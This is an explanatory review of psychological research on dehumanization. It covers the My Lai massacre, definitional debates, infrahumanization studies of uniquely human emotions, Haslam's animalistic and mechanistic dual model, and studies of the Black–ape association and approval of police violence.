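# Dehumanization: how people deny mind and feeling to others, and what this means between people and machines

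## What does it mean to see someone as less than human?

Dehumanization is seeing or treating someone as less than fully human. Historians and philosophers have written about it mostly in connection with war, genocide and racism. Psychologists began with the same subjects, but since about 2000 they have also looked for milder, everyday forms in hospitals and workplaces, between social classes, and lately between people and AI systems. In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, the psychologist Harriet Over, a critic of much of this work, divides its central claim into two parts: that people see the victims of violence between groups as similar to something nonhuman, and that seeing them this way makes them more vulnerable to harm. Researchers dispute both.

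The massacre at My Lai, in Vietnam, shows why the claim is attractive and why it is hard to check. On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company landed near the hamlet expecting to fight a battalion of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrilla force, and found old men, women and children. *The My Lai Massacre* (Kelman and Hamilton, 1989) reports that by about eight in the morning nobody the soldiers met was armed or aggressive. The soldiers killed them anyway, many in groups at a trail and in a drainage ditch, on the orders of Lieutenant William Calley. The US Army's investigators put the dead at 347 and the Vietnamese government at 504, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *William Calley Jr. and the My Lai Massacre*. The higher figure includes a neighbouring community, according to ABC News' *William Calley, who led the My Lai massacre that shamed US military* (2024).

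A court-martial convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering 22 people. During the trial, his lawyers gave the court a summary of his planned testimony. In *Calley's feeling* (1971), an agency report printed in New Zealand's Press, Calley "did not feel as if he was killing humans" but rather the enemy, with whom he could not speak or reason. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* has "animals" in place of "the enemy". The difference is large because a person can regard someone as an enemy without doubting that he is human. The lawyers also wrote the summary to support a plea that Calley's mind was impaired during the killings, so it is weak evidence of what he thought at the time.

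Other soldiers faced the same villagers and behaved differently. Private Paul Meadlo wept as he fired beside Calley. James Dursi would not shoot, and Ronald Grzesik refused an order to "finish them off". The killing can also be explained without assuming any particular view of the victims. The day before, the company had held a funeral for a sergeant killed by a booby trap, and many of the men wanted revenge. Their orders were vague, and some thought they had been told to kill everyone. Kelman and Hamilton call the massacre "a crime of obedience". Calley clearly treated the villagers as if their lives counted for nothing, but that does not settle whether he saw them as less than human, or whether seeing them that way made any difference to what he did.

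### Treating and thinking

Philosophers disagree about which of these the word "dehumanization" should name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) uses the term "harms-based approach" for the view that to dehumanize people is to treat them in a way that harms their humanity. Mari Mikkola, for example, counts an action as dehumanizing when it indefensibly sets back a legitimate human interest, such as staying alive or planning one's own life, and thereby damages the recognition of the person's value. The killings at My Lai fit this definition regardless of what Calley was thinking, though a white lie does not necessarily fit it.

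On the psychological approach, dehumanizing people means thinking of them as less than human. Someone can think of people this way without ever hurting them, and can also kill a person he regards as fully human. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith objects that the harms-based approach doesn't distinguish clearly enough between dehumanization and the harm it causes. This objection is close to decisive for anyone running an experiment, because if the definition already includes cruelty, there is no point in asking whether a certain view of others leads to cruelty.

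A drawback of the psychological approach is that it excludes some of what people call dehumanization. Critics of modern medicine, for example, complain that it dehumanizes patients through standard procedures, reliance on machines and neglect of what the patient feels. On the harms-based approach, that could be true of a hospital even if all its staff think of their patients as people, but on the psychological approach it is true only if somebody sees the patients as less than human. Experimental psychologists have mostly accepted this narrower definition, and this report uses it from here on.

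### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

People who take the psychological approach disagree about whether someone can be only partly dehumanized. Smith thinks this is impossible because, in his account, the dehumanizer believes that the victims have a subhuman essence, and an essence does not come in degrees. This essence is a hidden inner nature that they inherit and cannot lose. Judging that someone does not belong to the human category at all is called categorical dehumanization. Smith adds that the dehumanizer usually also believes, in contradiction, that the victims are human, because they look human and he cannot help responding to their faces. He makes this point partly to answer critics who think cruelty often presupposes seeing the victim as human.

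Other philosophers keep the all-or-nothing judgment and avoid the contradiction by giving "human" two senses. In laboratory studies, Ben Phillips found that people tend to agree that serial killers are biologically human but not "true humans". On this view, someone can know that his victims are biologically human and still deny that they are human in the sense that matters to him.

Social psychologists mostly study graded dehumanization, in which one person seems less humanlike than another. The most recent review of the field, *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026), treats dehumanization as a relative judgment that someone is less human than another person, or than the same person in another setting. On this account, the dehumanizer may still see many human qualities in the victim and need not literally believe that the victim is an animal or an object.

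How common dehumanization is depends a good deal on whether we define it as graded or categorical. Suppose that people, on average, credit strangers with slightly less capacity for guilt than their friends. This can count as mild dehumanization only under a graded definition, and Smith would say that it has nothing to do with how the Nazis saw Jews. The psychologist Paul Bloom complains that many researchers now apply the word to almost any case of thinking badly of others. His complaint has some merit, and researchers who prefer the graded definition have to show that a low rating reflects more than a poor opinion.

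### From massacres to everyday life

The early psychological theories grew out of the study of extreme violence, including the Holocaust and My Lai. In the 1970s Herbert Kelman, who later co-wrote the account of My Lai above, asked how the normal moral restraints on killing weaken when authorities sanction mass violence. *Dehumanization* (Haslam, 2006) summarizes his answer, which was that hostility leads to violence indirectly, by way of denying the victim two things we ordinarily grant other people. One is "identity", being a distinct individual who makes choices, and the other is "community", belonging to a network of people who care for each other. Once killers deny a person both, his suffering no longer stirs their compassion and they can use him as a means. Kelman also gave great weight to authority. *The policy context of torture* (Kelman, 2005) ties acts of torture to crimes higher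 in the hierarchy, where officials issue the orders and make the policy.

Albert Bandura looked for the explanation in the individual conscience. Most people condemn themselves when they hurt someone, and in Bandura's theory they can escape this by ceasing to see the victim as a person with feelings and hopes. He and two colleagues tested the idea in 1975, in one of the field's first experiments. In 1990 Susan Opotow widened the subject with the concept of moral exclusion, which means placing people outside the group to whom moral rules and fairness apply. Excluded people seem expendable or undeserving, so harming them seems acceptable. Opotow counts dehumanization as one of the extreme forms of moral exclusion. Milder forms include condescension, which is treating others as irrational children, and "technical orientation", which is focusing on efficiency and routine while losing sight of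 the people affected. Moral exclusion can result in genocide or in indifference to someone's suffering.

In 1989, Naomi Struch and Shalom Schwartz surveyed Israelis about an ultraorthodox Jewish outgroup (a group to which the respondents did not belong). Respondents who perceived more conflict with the outgroup were more willing to endorse aggression against it, and dehumanizing perceptions statistically accounted for part of that link. Favouritism towards the ingroup, the group a person counts as their own, was unrelated to aggression. This was an early sign that disregarding an outgroup's humanity may be distinct from preferring one's own group.

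Haslam criticized most of the older theories for never saying what humanness is, which left unclear what the dehumanizer denies. These theories also tied dehumanization to violence and intense hostility. From 2000, a group around the Belgian psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens weakened that link by reporting that people see their own group as having more of the emotions thought unique to humans than other groups have, even when the groups are not in conflict. In 2006, Haslam concluded more generally that dehumanization is an everyday phenomenon with roots in ordinary social thinking. A decade later, some researchers thought the field had drifted too far from its origins, and Kteily and Bruneau (2017), in *Darker Demons of Our Nature*, called for a return to studying open, conscious denials of humanity.

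The evidence still reflects this split. According to *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (2025), support for the claim that open dehumanization exposes groups to extreme harm comes mainly from the historical record, especially propaganda, while support for the milder forms comes mainly from laboratories. Both kinds of evidence have obvious gaps. A cartoon of Jews as rats is good evidence of what a propagandist wanted readers to believe, but much weaker evidence of what a camp guard believed. A volunteer filling in a questionnaire about emotions is in a very different situation from someone taking part in a killing.

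### Ways of measuring it

When dehumanization research moved into the laboratory, researchers generally assumed that volunteers would not admit to seeing a group as less than human. According to *Salience Matters* (2023), this is why they turned to indirect measures. The tools they now have differ in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Researchers distinguish between subtle and blatant measures of dehumanization. A measure is blatant to the extent that an ordinary person would readily recognize what it assesses, and subtle to the extent that they would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this definition from a review by Kteily and Landry (2022), *Dehumanization*. Asking how often members of a group feel nostalgia is subtle, because few people would guess the question's purpose. Asking respondents to place the group on a picture of human evolution, from an ape-like figure to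 a modern human, is blatant.

The other distinction is between explicit measures, where the researcher asks for a judgment and the respondent knowingly gives one, and implicit measures, where the researcher infers the judgment from something else, such as how fast people react to pairs of words and pictures. Phillip Goff and colleagues used implicit tasks in 2008 and found some evidence that Americans associate Black people with apes, without asking them whether they did.

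Both explicit and implicit measures can concern either blatant or subtle dehumanization. The nostalgia question is explicit but subtle, because respondents know they are judging the group but don't know why anyone wants the judgment. The evolution picture is explicit and blatant. Goff's tasks are implicit, but the association they test for would count as blatant under the definition in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025). Under that definition, dehumanization is blatant if a lay observer would readily recognize that the dehumanizer sees the group as less than fully human. Both distinctions are also matters of degree, and some tasks are hard to classify. In one, a doll's face gradually changes into a human one, and participants press a key when it first looks human to them.

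The word "implicit" is ambiguous. Some psychologists use it to mean only that the measure is indirect, while others mean that the attitude itself is unconscious. Goff and colleagues claimed that the attitude was unconscious, but several other teams with similar tasks did not. A difference in reaction times does not settle whether an attitude is unconscious, since people may be well aware of an association that they would rather not report.

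### Moral concern, and how to read the results

Dehumanization matters mainly because of its bearing on moral concern, the readiness to count another's interests. Researchers cannot observe that readiness directly, so they measure various outcomes instead. Some look at whether people help a member of the outgroup. Others ask about punishment, including the death penalty, or about support for torture and other war crimes, political violence and military attack. Bruneau and Kteily (2017), in *The enemy as animal*, asked Israelis about their willingness to negotiate with Palestinians, their support for collective aggression and the civilian casualties they would accept.

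These outcomes are not interchangeable. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization* (2026) distinguishes two ways dehumanization may promote harm. It may loosen people's moral restraints on hurting others, or it may make them indifferent to others' suffering. Indifference would be easiest to see in a failure to help, and loosened restraint in support for attack. Most of the outcomes are also questionnaire answers, and approving of an air strike on paper is different from carrying one out. Even under the same orders, soldiers at My Lai acted differently from one another.

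Studies report most of their results in one of three forms.

- A **correlation** (*r*) runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 for no straight-line relation.
- A **standardized regression coefficient** (*β*) is the expected difference in the outcome, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread in a set of scores), between people who differ by one standard deviation on the predictor and are alike on the other predictors in the analysis.
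- **Cohen's *d*** is the gap between the averages of two groups, again in standard deviations; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The second figure matters a great deal because people who deny a group's humanity often dislike it intensely as well. Dislike alone could therefore explain a simple correlation between dehumanization and support for violence. A coefficient for dehumanization from an analysis that also includes dislike addresses this problem, but only to the extent that the researchers measured dislike well.

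Neither figure shows whether the dehumanizing view or the harm came first. Kelman and Bandura supposed that such a view helps people to do harm, but people may also adopt it to live with harm they have already done. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change how participants see the target and then compare their behaviour with that of a control group. They usually measure the difference with Cohen's *d*.

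## Do people credit their own group with more of the emotions thought unique to humans?

Leyens and his colleagues coined "infrahumanization", as a milder term than "dehumanization", for the belief that members of another group are human, but less fully so than members of one's own. *The emotional side of prejudice* (Leyens, Paladino and colleagues, 2000) set out the theory. *Psychological essentialism and the differential attribution of uniquely human emotions to ingroups and outgroups* (Leyens, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2001) reported three experiments that tested it.

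### A human essence kept for one's own group

The theory starts from essentialism, psychologists' term for the habit of explaining what a thing is like by its essence, or hidden nature. Most of us think of tigers this way, but not tables, which are tables only because people made them for a purpose. Nations and professions are more like tables, since people created them. But the psychologists Rothbart and Taylor argued in 1992 that people treat such groups like species and attribute the differences between them to different essences.

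Leyens and colleagues combined this with the common tendency to rank one's own group above others. They thought that people who believe groups differ in essence, and that their own is the best, would unknowingly credit other groups with less of the human essence than their own.

To find out what ordinary people see as the human essence, researchers asked students in Belgium and Tenerife to list what best defines human nature. The most frequent answers were intelligence, "sentiments" and language, according to *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation* (Demoulin, Rodriguez Torres and colleagues, 2004), a review by the same research group. The researchers treated each of these as necessary for being fully human, so that denying a group any one of them makes it seem less human. The lists don't establish this, because a student can name language as typical of humans without thinking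 that someone who lacks it is less human.

The researchers focused on emotions partly because members of a poor minority can believe that they feel more deeply than a powerful majority, even if they would find it hard to claim that they are more intelligent. One immigrant from South America described their own people as poor and badly educated, then told the researchers, "Still, I feel that we have something you do not have."

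The students' word "sentiment" is French for emotions that only humans have, while "émotion" covers those that animals have too. English has no such pair of words, but English speakers make much the same distinction. Demoulin, Leyens and colleagues (2004) collected ratings in three countries and four languages and found close agreement about which emotions are unique to humans. Raters placed guilt, shame, hope and love, known as secondary emotions, near the human end of the scale. Fear, anger, surprise and pleasure, which people think animals share, are known as primary emotions. The ratings form a continuum, so researchers choose where to divide the two groups.

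The theory's main prediction is that people will attribute more secondary emotions, including unpleasant ones, to their own group than to another, but about the same primary emotions to both. People who simply favour their own group should instead give it the pleasant emotions and leave the unpleasant ones to everyone else, since they have no obvious reason to claim extra guilt and shame.

### How the test works

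A typical study has four steps.

1. One sample of people rates how uniquely human each emotion is.
2. The researchers choose words from both ends of the scale, trying to make the secondary and primary words equally pleasant or unpleasant.
3. A different sample says which emotions are typical of their own group and which of another group.
4. The researchers compare the gap between the groups for secondary emotions with the gap for primary emotions.

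In the second of the 2001 experiments, Canary Islanders and mainland Spaniards received a list of 26 words, including emotions of both kinds, "intelligence", "talent", and filler words about competence and warmth. Each participant picked about 12 words they thought typical of one group. Half judged their own group and half judged the other, so nobody compared the two directly.

Suppose that such a study offers six words of each type and produces the averages below. The numbers are invented.

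| Type of emotion | Words picked for own group | Words picked for other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary, pleasant (love, hope) | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Secondary, unpleasant (guilt, shame) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Primary, pleasant (pleasure, joy) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Primary, unpleasant (fear, anger) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

The average gap between participants' own group and the other group is 0.7 for secondary emotions and 0.1 for primary ones. The infrahumanization effect is the difference between these gaps, 0.6. The primary gap is subtracted because participants might think of their own group as more emotional in every way, which would also produce a gap in secondary emotions.

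Suppose participants merely like their own group, and so pick 0.8 more pleasant words and 0.8 fewer unpleasant words for it, among both the primary and the secondary words. The pleasant and unpleasant gaps cancel out and the effect is zero. But they cancel only if the secondary words are no more flattering than the primary ones. Critics suspect that the secondary words are usually more flattering, a concern raised in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*

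The results matched the prediction. Islanders and mainlanders both picked more secondary emotions, pleasant and unpleasant, for their own group than for the other, and assigned primary emotions equally to both. The islanders, who had the lower status, rated the two groups as equally intelligent, while the mainlanders rated their own group as more intelligent.

The third experiment used no emotion words in the judgment itself. Islanders watched two series of numbers, one for islanders and one for mainlanders, and kept a running estimate of each average. Some participants thought the numbers stood for calcium levels, others for primary emotions, and others for secondary emotions. The final estimates for the two groups differed only when the numbers stood for secondary emotions, mostly because participants underestimated the mainlanders' average. The flattering sound of a particular word is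 unlikely to explain this result, though participants had seen lists of examples beforehand.

There is less evidence that belief in essences explains the effect. In a 2002 experiment that Demoulin and colleagues describe in their review, researchers grouped psychology students at random, by favourite colour, or by whether they wanted to work with children or adults. Students in all three conditions favoured their own group when handing out points, but only those grouped by colour or career attributed more secondary emotions to it. The degree to which students identified with their group and believed it had an essence statistically accounted for the difference. But the colour and career groups had also spent five minutes writing about what made their group unique, while the random groups wrote about waste and the environment, so the exercise may have mattered as much as the grouping. The researchers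 also counted only pleasant secondary emotions.

### The association test

Paladino, Leyens and colleagues (2002), in *Differential Association of Uniquely and Non Uniquely Human Emotions with the Ingroup*, looked for the same pattern in reaction times. They used the Implicit Association Test, in which participants press one of two keys to sort names and emotion words, shown one at a time, as fast as they can. In one round, own-group names share a key with secondary emotions, and other-group names share a key with primary emotions. Another round reverses the pairings. If people link their own group more closely with secondary emotions, they should sort faster when the two share a key.

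They were faster in all four experiments. Here *d* compares the same people's times in the two rounds.

| Participants | Other group | Emotions | Expected pairing | Swapped pairing | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 Belgian students | North Africans | Pleasant | 826 ms | 883 ms | 0.66 |
| 22 students in Tenerife | North Africans | Unpleasant | 759 ms | 800 ms | 0.67 |
| 22 Belgian students | North Africans | Pleasant | 802 ms | 875 ms | 0.85 |
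| 15 French-speaking Belgian students | Dutch-speaking Belgians | Pleasant | 1,086 ms | 1,248 ms | 1.05 |

The experiment with unpleasant emotions is the most useful evidence against mere favouritism, since participants were quicker to pair their own group with words like "remorse" and "despair" than with "fear" and "rage". The experiment in which Dutch-speaking Belgians were the other group shows that the effect doesn't depend on that group being poor or stigmatized, because Dutch speakers are the majority in Belgium and have more political and economic power.

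The samples were small, however, and in both of these experiments everyone did the swapped pairing first, so some of the later speed may be due to practice. Paladino and colleagues had varied the order in their first experiment and found that it didn't affect the result, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

In their third experiment, Paladino and colleagues also ran the ordinary version of the test, with pleasant and unpleasant words in place of emotions. The difference was again 73 milliseconds. People's scores on the two versions correlated at *r* = 0.37, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggested that the tests might measure partly different things, but with a sample of about twenty, the result is compatible with a true correlation of zero or a fairly strong one.

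Another limit of the association test is that it combines four possible links into a single score. People may respond quickly because they link their own group with secondary emotions, the other group with primary emotions, or both. The word-picking studies are better evidence that the effect comes from secondary emotions.

### What else sets secondary emotions apart

People tend to rate the emotions they consider uniquely human as less visible, longer lasting, later to appear in a child's development, more closely tied to morality, and more dependent on thought. They also see these emotions as coming from within the person and varying more between cultures. In *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues (2023) conclude that a participant who gives another group fewer secondary emotions may think its members are less moral,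 less mature or less thoughtful, without holding any view of their human essence.

An even more innocent explanation is that people might credit their own group with more secondary emotions because they know it better. Anyone can see that a stranger is frightened, but it usually takes acquaintance to notice that he is ashamed. Cortes and colleagues tested this by asking Canary Islanders to pick words for themselves, for islanders or for mainlanders. If familiarity were the explanation, participants should have given themselves the most secondary emotions, since people know their own feelings best. Instead they gave islanders the most, themselves fewer, and mainlanders the fewest. When participants each judged both themselves and a group, they gave themselves as many as they gave islanders and more than they gave mainlanders. This counts against familiarity as the main cause, although Demoulin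 and colleagues accept that it may play some part.

Morality and thoughtfulness are harder to rule out, because they are arguably part of what people mean by "human". In *Beyond secondary emotions*, Viki, Winchester and colleagues replaced the emotions with words related to humans and to animals. Participants were again faster when the human words shared a key with their own group. In a later study, Viki and colleagues found the same tendency for pleasant and unpleasant words. These results help to show that the effect isn't limited to lists of emotions.

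People may also consider a group's circumstances. They might expect a poor minority to feel resentment because of how others treat it, whatever they believe about its nature. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues think this could explain why some studies failed to find the effect.

### Does it affect whether people help?

Cuddy, Rock and Norton (2007) tested the link with moral concern two weeks after Hurricane Katrina struck the southern United States in 2005, and reported the results in *Aid in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*. They handed out 238 questionnaires at a New Jersey train station, received 116 back and analysed 91, from 62 White and 29 Black or Latino participants. Each participant read an invented news story about a mother searching for her two-year-old son. The mother was called either Tanesha Johnson or Amanda Johnson, to suggest that she was Black or White. Participants rated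 how strongly she felt seven secondary emotions, such as grief and remorse, and seven primary ones, such as fear and pain. Then they said whether they intended to volunteer for the relief effort.

Participants credited a mother from the other racial group with less secondary emotion than one from their own (*p* = 0.02 for the overall pattern), but primary emotion showed no such pattern. Most of the difference came from the Black and Latino participants, who averaged 1.77 for the Black mother and 1.37 for the White mother on a weighted scale. White participants averaged 1.67 for the White mother and 1.60 for the Black mother, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cuddy and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage of racism had made White participants more guarded. They may be right, but the study then offers little support for its premise that middle-class White Americans failed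 to see the anguish of Katrina's mostly Black, Latino and poor victims.

The result about helping looks stronger. Among people who had read about a mother from the other group, those who credited her with more secondary emotion were more likely to say they would volunteer (a coefficient of 3.41, *p* < 0.01). Primary emotion did not predict willingness to volunteer, nor did secondary emotion when the mother belonged to the participant's own group.

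The coefficient comes from a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a "yes", so it is not a standardized *β*. Taken literally, it means that each extra point of secondary emotion multiplies the odds of volunteering by about 30, with a margin of error from roughly 2.5 to more than 300. The estimate is this imprecise because very few people said yes. Only 17 percent of those who read about a mother from the other group, or about seven people, intended to volunteer.

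There are other reasons for caution. The story left the boy's fate open, and a reader who assumed he had died would expect more grief and mourning. Cuddy and colleagues classified emotions by averaging ratings of human uniqueness, thoughtfulness and morality, so their results can't separate the three. The outcome was only what people said they intended to do, and the link to it is a correlation.

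Vaes and colleagues had earlier measured something closer to behaviour, in an experiment that Demoulin and colleagues report. They sent staff at Belgian universities an apparently misdirected email that asked for scientific help and expressed either a primary or a secondary emotion. When the sender seemed to be a fellow university researcher, a secondary emotion drew warmer replies than a primary one, with an average solidarity score of −0.18 compared with −0.96. When the sender worked for a private firm, the score was lower for a secondary emotion (−1.13 compared with −0.67), but the difference was not statistically significant. The lack of benefit to outsiders is hard to reconcile with the Katrina result. Cuddy and colleagues reply that inferring an outsider's grief is different from hearing him announce it, which people may resent.

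### Infrahumanizing people one's own group has killed

People may also infrahumanize a group because of harm already done to it. In *Not quite human*, Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006) tested this in three experiments by telling participants about mass killings of aliens by humans, of Australian Aborigines by the British, and of Native Americans by White Americans. In the alien experiment, participants read that humans either were or were not responsible for many deaths, then rated how much the aliens felt each of 59 emotions. The researchers correlated each participant's ratings with earlier ratings of how uniquely human each emotion is. A lower correlation means the participant credited the aliens with less of the uniquely human emotions.

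Participants infrahumanized the victims more when their own group was responsible for the deaths. Knowing that many victims had died did not have this effect on its own. Participants also felt more collective guilt when their group was responsible, but how guilty they felt was unrelated to how much they infrahumanized the victims. Castano and Giner-Sorolla suggest that thinking less of the victims helps people recover their peace of mind, and that people may do this while also supporting reparations.

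*What do I Care?* (Čehajić and colleagues, 2009) reported similar opposing effects in Chile (124 participants) and after the Bosnian war (158). Reminding people of their own group's responsibility increased their empathy for the victims by leading them to accept that responsibility, but also reduced it by leading them to credit the victims with fewer secondary emotions.

Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025), in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, point out that the evidence in both papers is weak. Several samples were small groups of students. The crucial test was whether responsibility changed the secondary emotions more than the primary ones, and this difference was not statistically significant in the alien experiment or in either of Čehajić's.

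Brennan and colleagues then ran three larger studies whose predictions and methods they had registered in advance. In one, 252 UK residents read about people in Lagos, Nigeria. A third read that climate change was harming Lagos and that UK residents shared the blame, a third read that oil companies were to blame, and a third read nothing about harm. The studies' other topic was exploitative work in the clothing industry. Participants accepted the responsibility assigned to them, but they did not deny the victims secondary emotions. They thought that people who had suffered harm felt more negative emotion, both primary and secondary.

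These studies do not exactly repeat the earlier work. Buying a cheap shirt or driving a car probably troubles a person's conscience much less than a massacre committed by their own nation, so the effect could exist for mass killing but not here. Still, the original evidence was weak even for mass killing, and a large study of that case would be needed to show whether people infrahumanize those their own group has killed.

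## How does likening people to animals differ from likening them to machines?

Leyens and his colleagues treated humanness as whatever separates people from animals. But people also insult each other by comparing them to machines. Someone who calls a manager a robot means that he seems cold or follows rules without caring what anyone feels, not that he lacks language or a capacity for guilt. The psychologist Nick Haslam proposed that insults like this deny a different kind of humanness from the one Leyens studied. His dual model distinguishes animalistic dehumanization, which makes people seem like animals, from mechanistic dehumanization, which makes them seem like objects or machines.

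### Two senses of "human"

The features most central to a kind of thing may not be the ones that set it apart from its nearest relatives. Haslam gives the example of wings, which are central to being a bird but don't distinguish birds from all other creatures. Curiosity might likewise be central to being human even though other animals are curious.

In *More human than you* (2005), Haslam, Bain and colleagues tested whether ordinary people make this distinction. In three studies, participants rated how far personality traits were "exclusively or uniquely human" and how far they were "an aspect of human nature". In every study, the traits' average ratings on the two questions were either unrelated or negatively correlated. They would have been positively correlated if people had a single idea of humanness.

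Participants rated traits such as "analytical", "artistic", "idealistic" and "absentminded" as unique to humans, and traits such as "curious", "emotional", "passionate" and "sociable" as part of human nature. They thought that human nature traits were common in all cultures, appeared early in life and were deep-seated, while uniquely human traits were less widespread and appeared later. Haslam compares human uniqueness to the Enlightenment view of humanity, which emphasizes reason and cultivation, and human nature to the Romantic view, which emphasizes passion and imagination.

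Schwartz and Struch, whose survey of Israelis was among the early studies of dehumanization, assumed that values such as equality and helpfulness raise people above their animal nature. Haslam cites later research in which people saw such qualities as part of human nature instead.

| | Human uniqueness traits | Human nature traits |
|---|---|---|
| Typical content | Civility, refinement, rationality, self-control, moral sensibility | Warmth, emotional depth, openness, a will of one's own |
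| Nonhuman contrast | Animals | Machines and objects |
| Form of denial | Animalistic dehumanization | Mechanistic dehumanization |
| How the person then seems | Coarse, childish, driven by appetite | Cold, rigid, passive, interchangeable |
| Expected feeling towards the person | Disgust, contempt | Indifference |

The rating studies support only the division of traits. Separate evidence for the contrasts with animals and machines appears in In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, an article for general readers by Haslam's research group. It reports that people in three cultures distinguished humans from animals by human uniqueness traits and from robots by human nature traits. It also says that these two dimensions closely resemble agency and experience, the two capacities by which people sort minds.

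Haslam draws on earlier writers to suggest which feelings accompany each comparison. Those who describe comparisons with animals often mention disgust and humiliation, and the comparison usually places the victim lower on some scale of development. A person who seems like a machine is seen more as distant than as lower, like a foreigner or an alien, and Haslam thinks others are more likely to feel indifferent than disgusted.

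### Why the two dimensions are independent

A trait can score high on both human uniqueness and human nature, on only one of them, or on neither. In-Mind gives an example of each. People see imagination as both unique to humans and part of human nature. They see politeness as unique to humans but not part of human nature, presumably because children have to learn it. They see curiosity as part of human nature but not unique to humans, and timidity as neither.

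If the dimensions are independent, a person can deny someone either kind of humanness or both. Haslam's example of denying both is violent pornography, which may present women as objects and also as degraded.

However, people's judgments of groups may not be independent even though the traits are. The 2005 correlations were calculated across traits, so they show that politeness and curiosity are human in different ways. Someone who detests a group may rate it low on both, and the two denials would then be correlated simply because of the dislike. This problem is greatest for human nature traits, since most of the ones people rate highly are pleasant, and critics have made it a central objection to trait measures.

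Haslam's findings also pose a problem for infrahumanization theory. Leyens had argued that people deny other groups part of the human essence, but Haslam's participants treated only human nature traits as essence-like. They saw human uniqueness traits, which have more in common with Leyens's secondary emotions, as learned. Haslam suggests that people may see two groups as deeply and naturally different, like separate species, without thinking that the qualities one group supposedly lacks are inborn. This is coherent, but it makes "human essence" a misleading name for those qualities.

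David Livingstone Smith has objected that the dual model fits Nazi antisemitism badly, because Nazi ideologues thought of Jews as intelligent, rational and highly competent. One possible reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone can recognize a victim's intelligence and still deny that he has a good moral character. This reply saves the model, but rationality and moral sensibility are both human uniqueness traits, so if people can grant one and deny the other, "animalistic dehumanization" covers some very different views of the victim.

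### Which groups people liken to animals or machines

In *Animals and androids*, Loughnan and Haslam (2007) looked for both kinds of likeness in groups that few people hate. The stereotypical artist is imaginative and spirited but lacks restraint, so under the dual model artists should seem closer to animals. The stereotypical businessperson is rational and self-controlled but unemotional and conforming, so should seem closer to machines.

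The researchers used the go/no-go association task. Words flashed on a screen for less than a second, and students decided whether each belonged to one of two categories, such as artists and animals, or to neither. People generally do better at the task when they already connect the two categories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Animals and Androids*, students associated artists more with words like "beast" and "primates", and businesspeople more with words like "android" and "artificial". They also associated artists with human nature traits and businesspeople with human uniqueness traits.

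These results are weaker evidence of dehumanization than they may seem. The task compares animals with machines, so it can show that artists seem more like animals than like androids, but not that artists seem more like animals than other people do. Students who thought of artists as fully human and quite unlike machines could have produced the same result. One of the machine words was "computer", which students may connect with businesspeople merely because businesspeople work at computers all day. Loughnan and Haslam themselves say that their findings don't show that people directly liken certain groups to nonhumans.

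*Afterimages of savages* (Saminaden, Loughnan and Haslam, 2010) avoids the main problem by comparing one group of people with another. Participants associated indigenous and other traditional peoples with animals and with children more readily than they did people from industrialized societies, and credited traditional peoples with fewer human uniqueness traits. Part of the association with animals may come from picturing hunters and herders, who live among animals. That would not explain the association with children, which resembles how colonial writers portrayed "primitive" peoples.

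The traits people deny also seem to depend on the group they are judging. In-Mind reports that White Australians attributed more human uniqueness traits to themselves than to Indigenous Australians, and more human nature traits to themselves than to Asian Australians. Asian Australians attributed more human uniqueness traits to themselves than to White Australians. The dual model was designed to capture this pattern, and a measure based only on the contrast with animals would have missed the difference in human nature traits.

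Haslam also thinks that mechanistic dehumanization, unlike infrahumanization, commonly occurs between individuals. In the 2005 studies, students credited themselves with more human nature traits than the average student, but not with more human uniqueness traits. They also claimed more of the undesirable human nature traits, so vanity alone doesn't explain the result. In-Mind concludes that the average person seems "more robotic" to us than we do to ourselves. That is strong wording, because we know our own moods and longings directly and have to guess at other people's. We could easily rate a stranger as less emotional without thinking of him as mechanical.

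### Apes and approval of police violence

For centuries, racists have compared Black people to apes, and the comparison helped justify slavery. In *Not Yet Human* (2008), Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues asked whether Americans still make this association and whether it affects their judgments of violence.

In the first of six studies, 121 male students at Stanford University saw Black faces, White faces or a meaningless image for 30 milliseconds each, too briefly to notice. They then watched blurred drawings of animals become clearer over 41 frames and pressed a key when they recognized each animal. Students who had seen Black faces recognized apes after 20.2 frames on average, compared with 22.8 for those who had seen no faces and 26.2 for those who had seen White faces. White and non-White students showed the same pattern, though only seven of the participants were Black. Students' scores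 on a questionnaire about racism made no difference.

The researchers then tried to rule out other explanations, including that White people associate apes with any outgroup. They flashed drawings of apes at 49 White students and then showed them a Black face and an Asian face side by side. The students noticed a dot faster when it appeared where the Black face had been than where the Asian face had been. There was no such difference without the ape drawings.

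The link between Black people and apes does not seem to come from associating apes with violence or with Africa. Sixty-five White students sorted names and animal words in a version of the Implicit Association Test, and were faster when Black names shared a key with apes than with big cats, which other raters had judged more violent and more African than apes. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for a separate measure of implicit dislike of Black people. Only 9 percent of the students said they knew of a stereotype that Black people are like apes. Some may have been too embarrassed to admit it, although 94 percent admitted knowing the stereotype that Black people are violent.

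The fifth study dealt with moral concern. The researchers showed White male students words for apes or for big cats, again too briefly for them to notice. The students then watched a two-minute video of several police officers beating a suspect after a long chase. A photograph at the start led them to believe that the suspect was either Black or White. They rated how justified the beating was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers analysed the answers of 115 students.

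| Suspect | After ape words | After big-cat words |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.88 | 2.90 |
| White | 2.86 | 3.13 |

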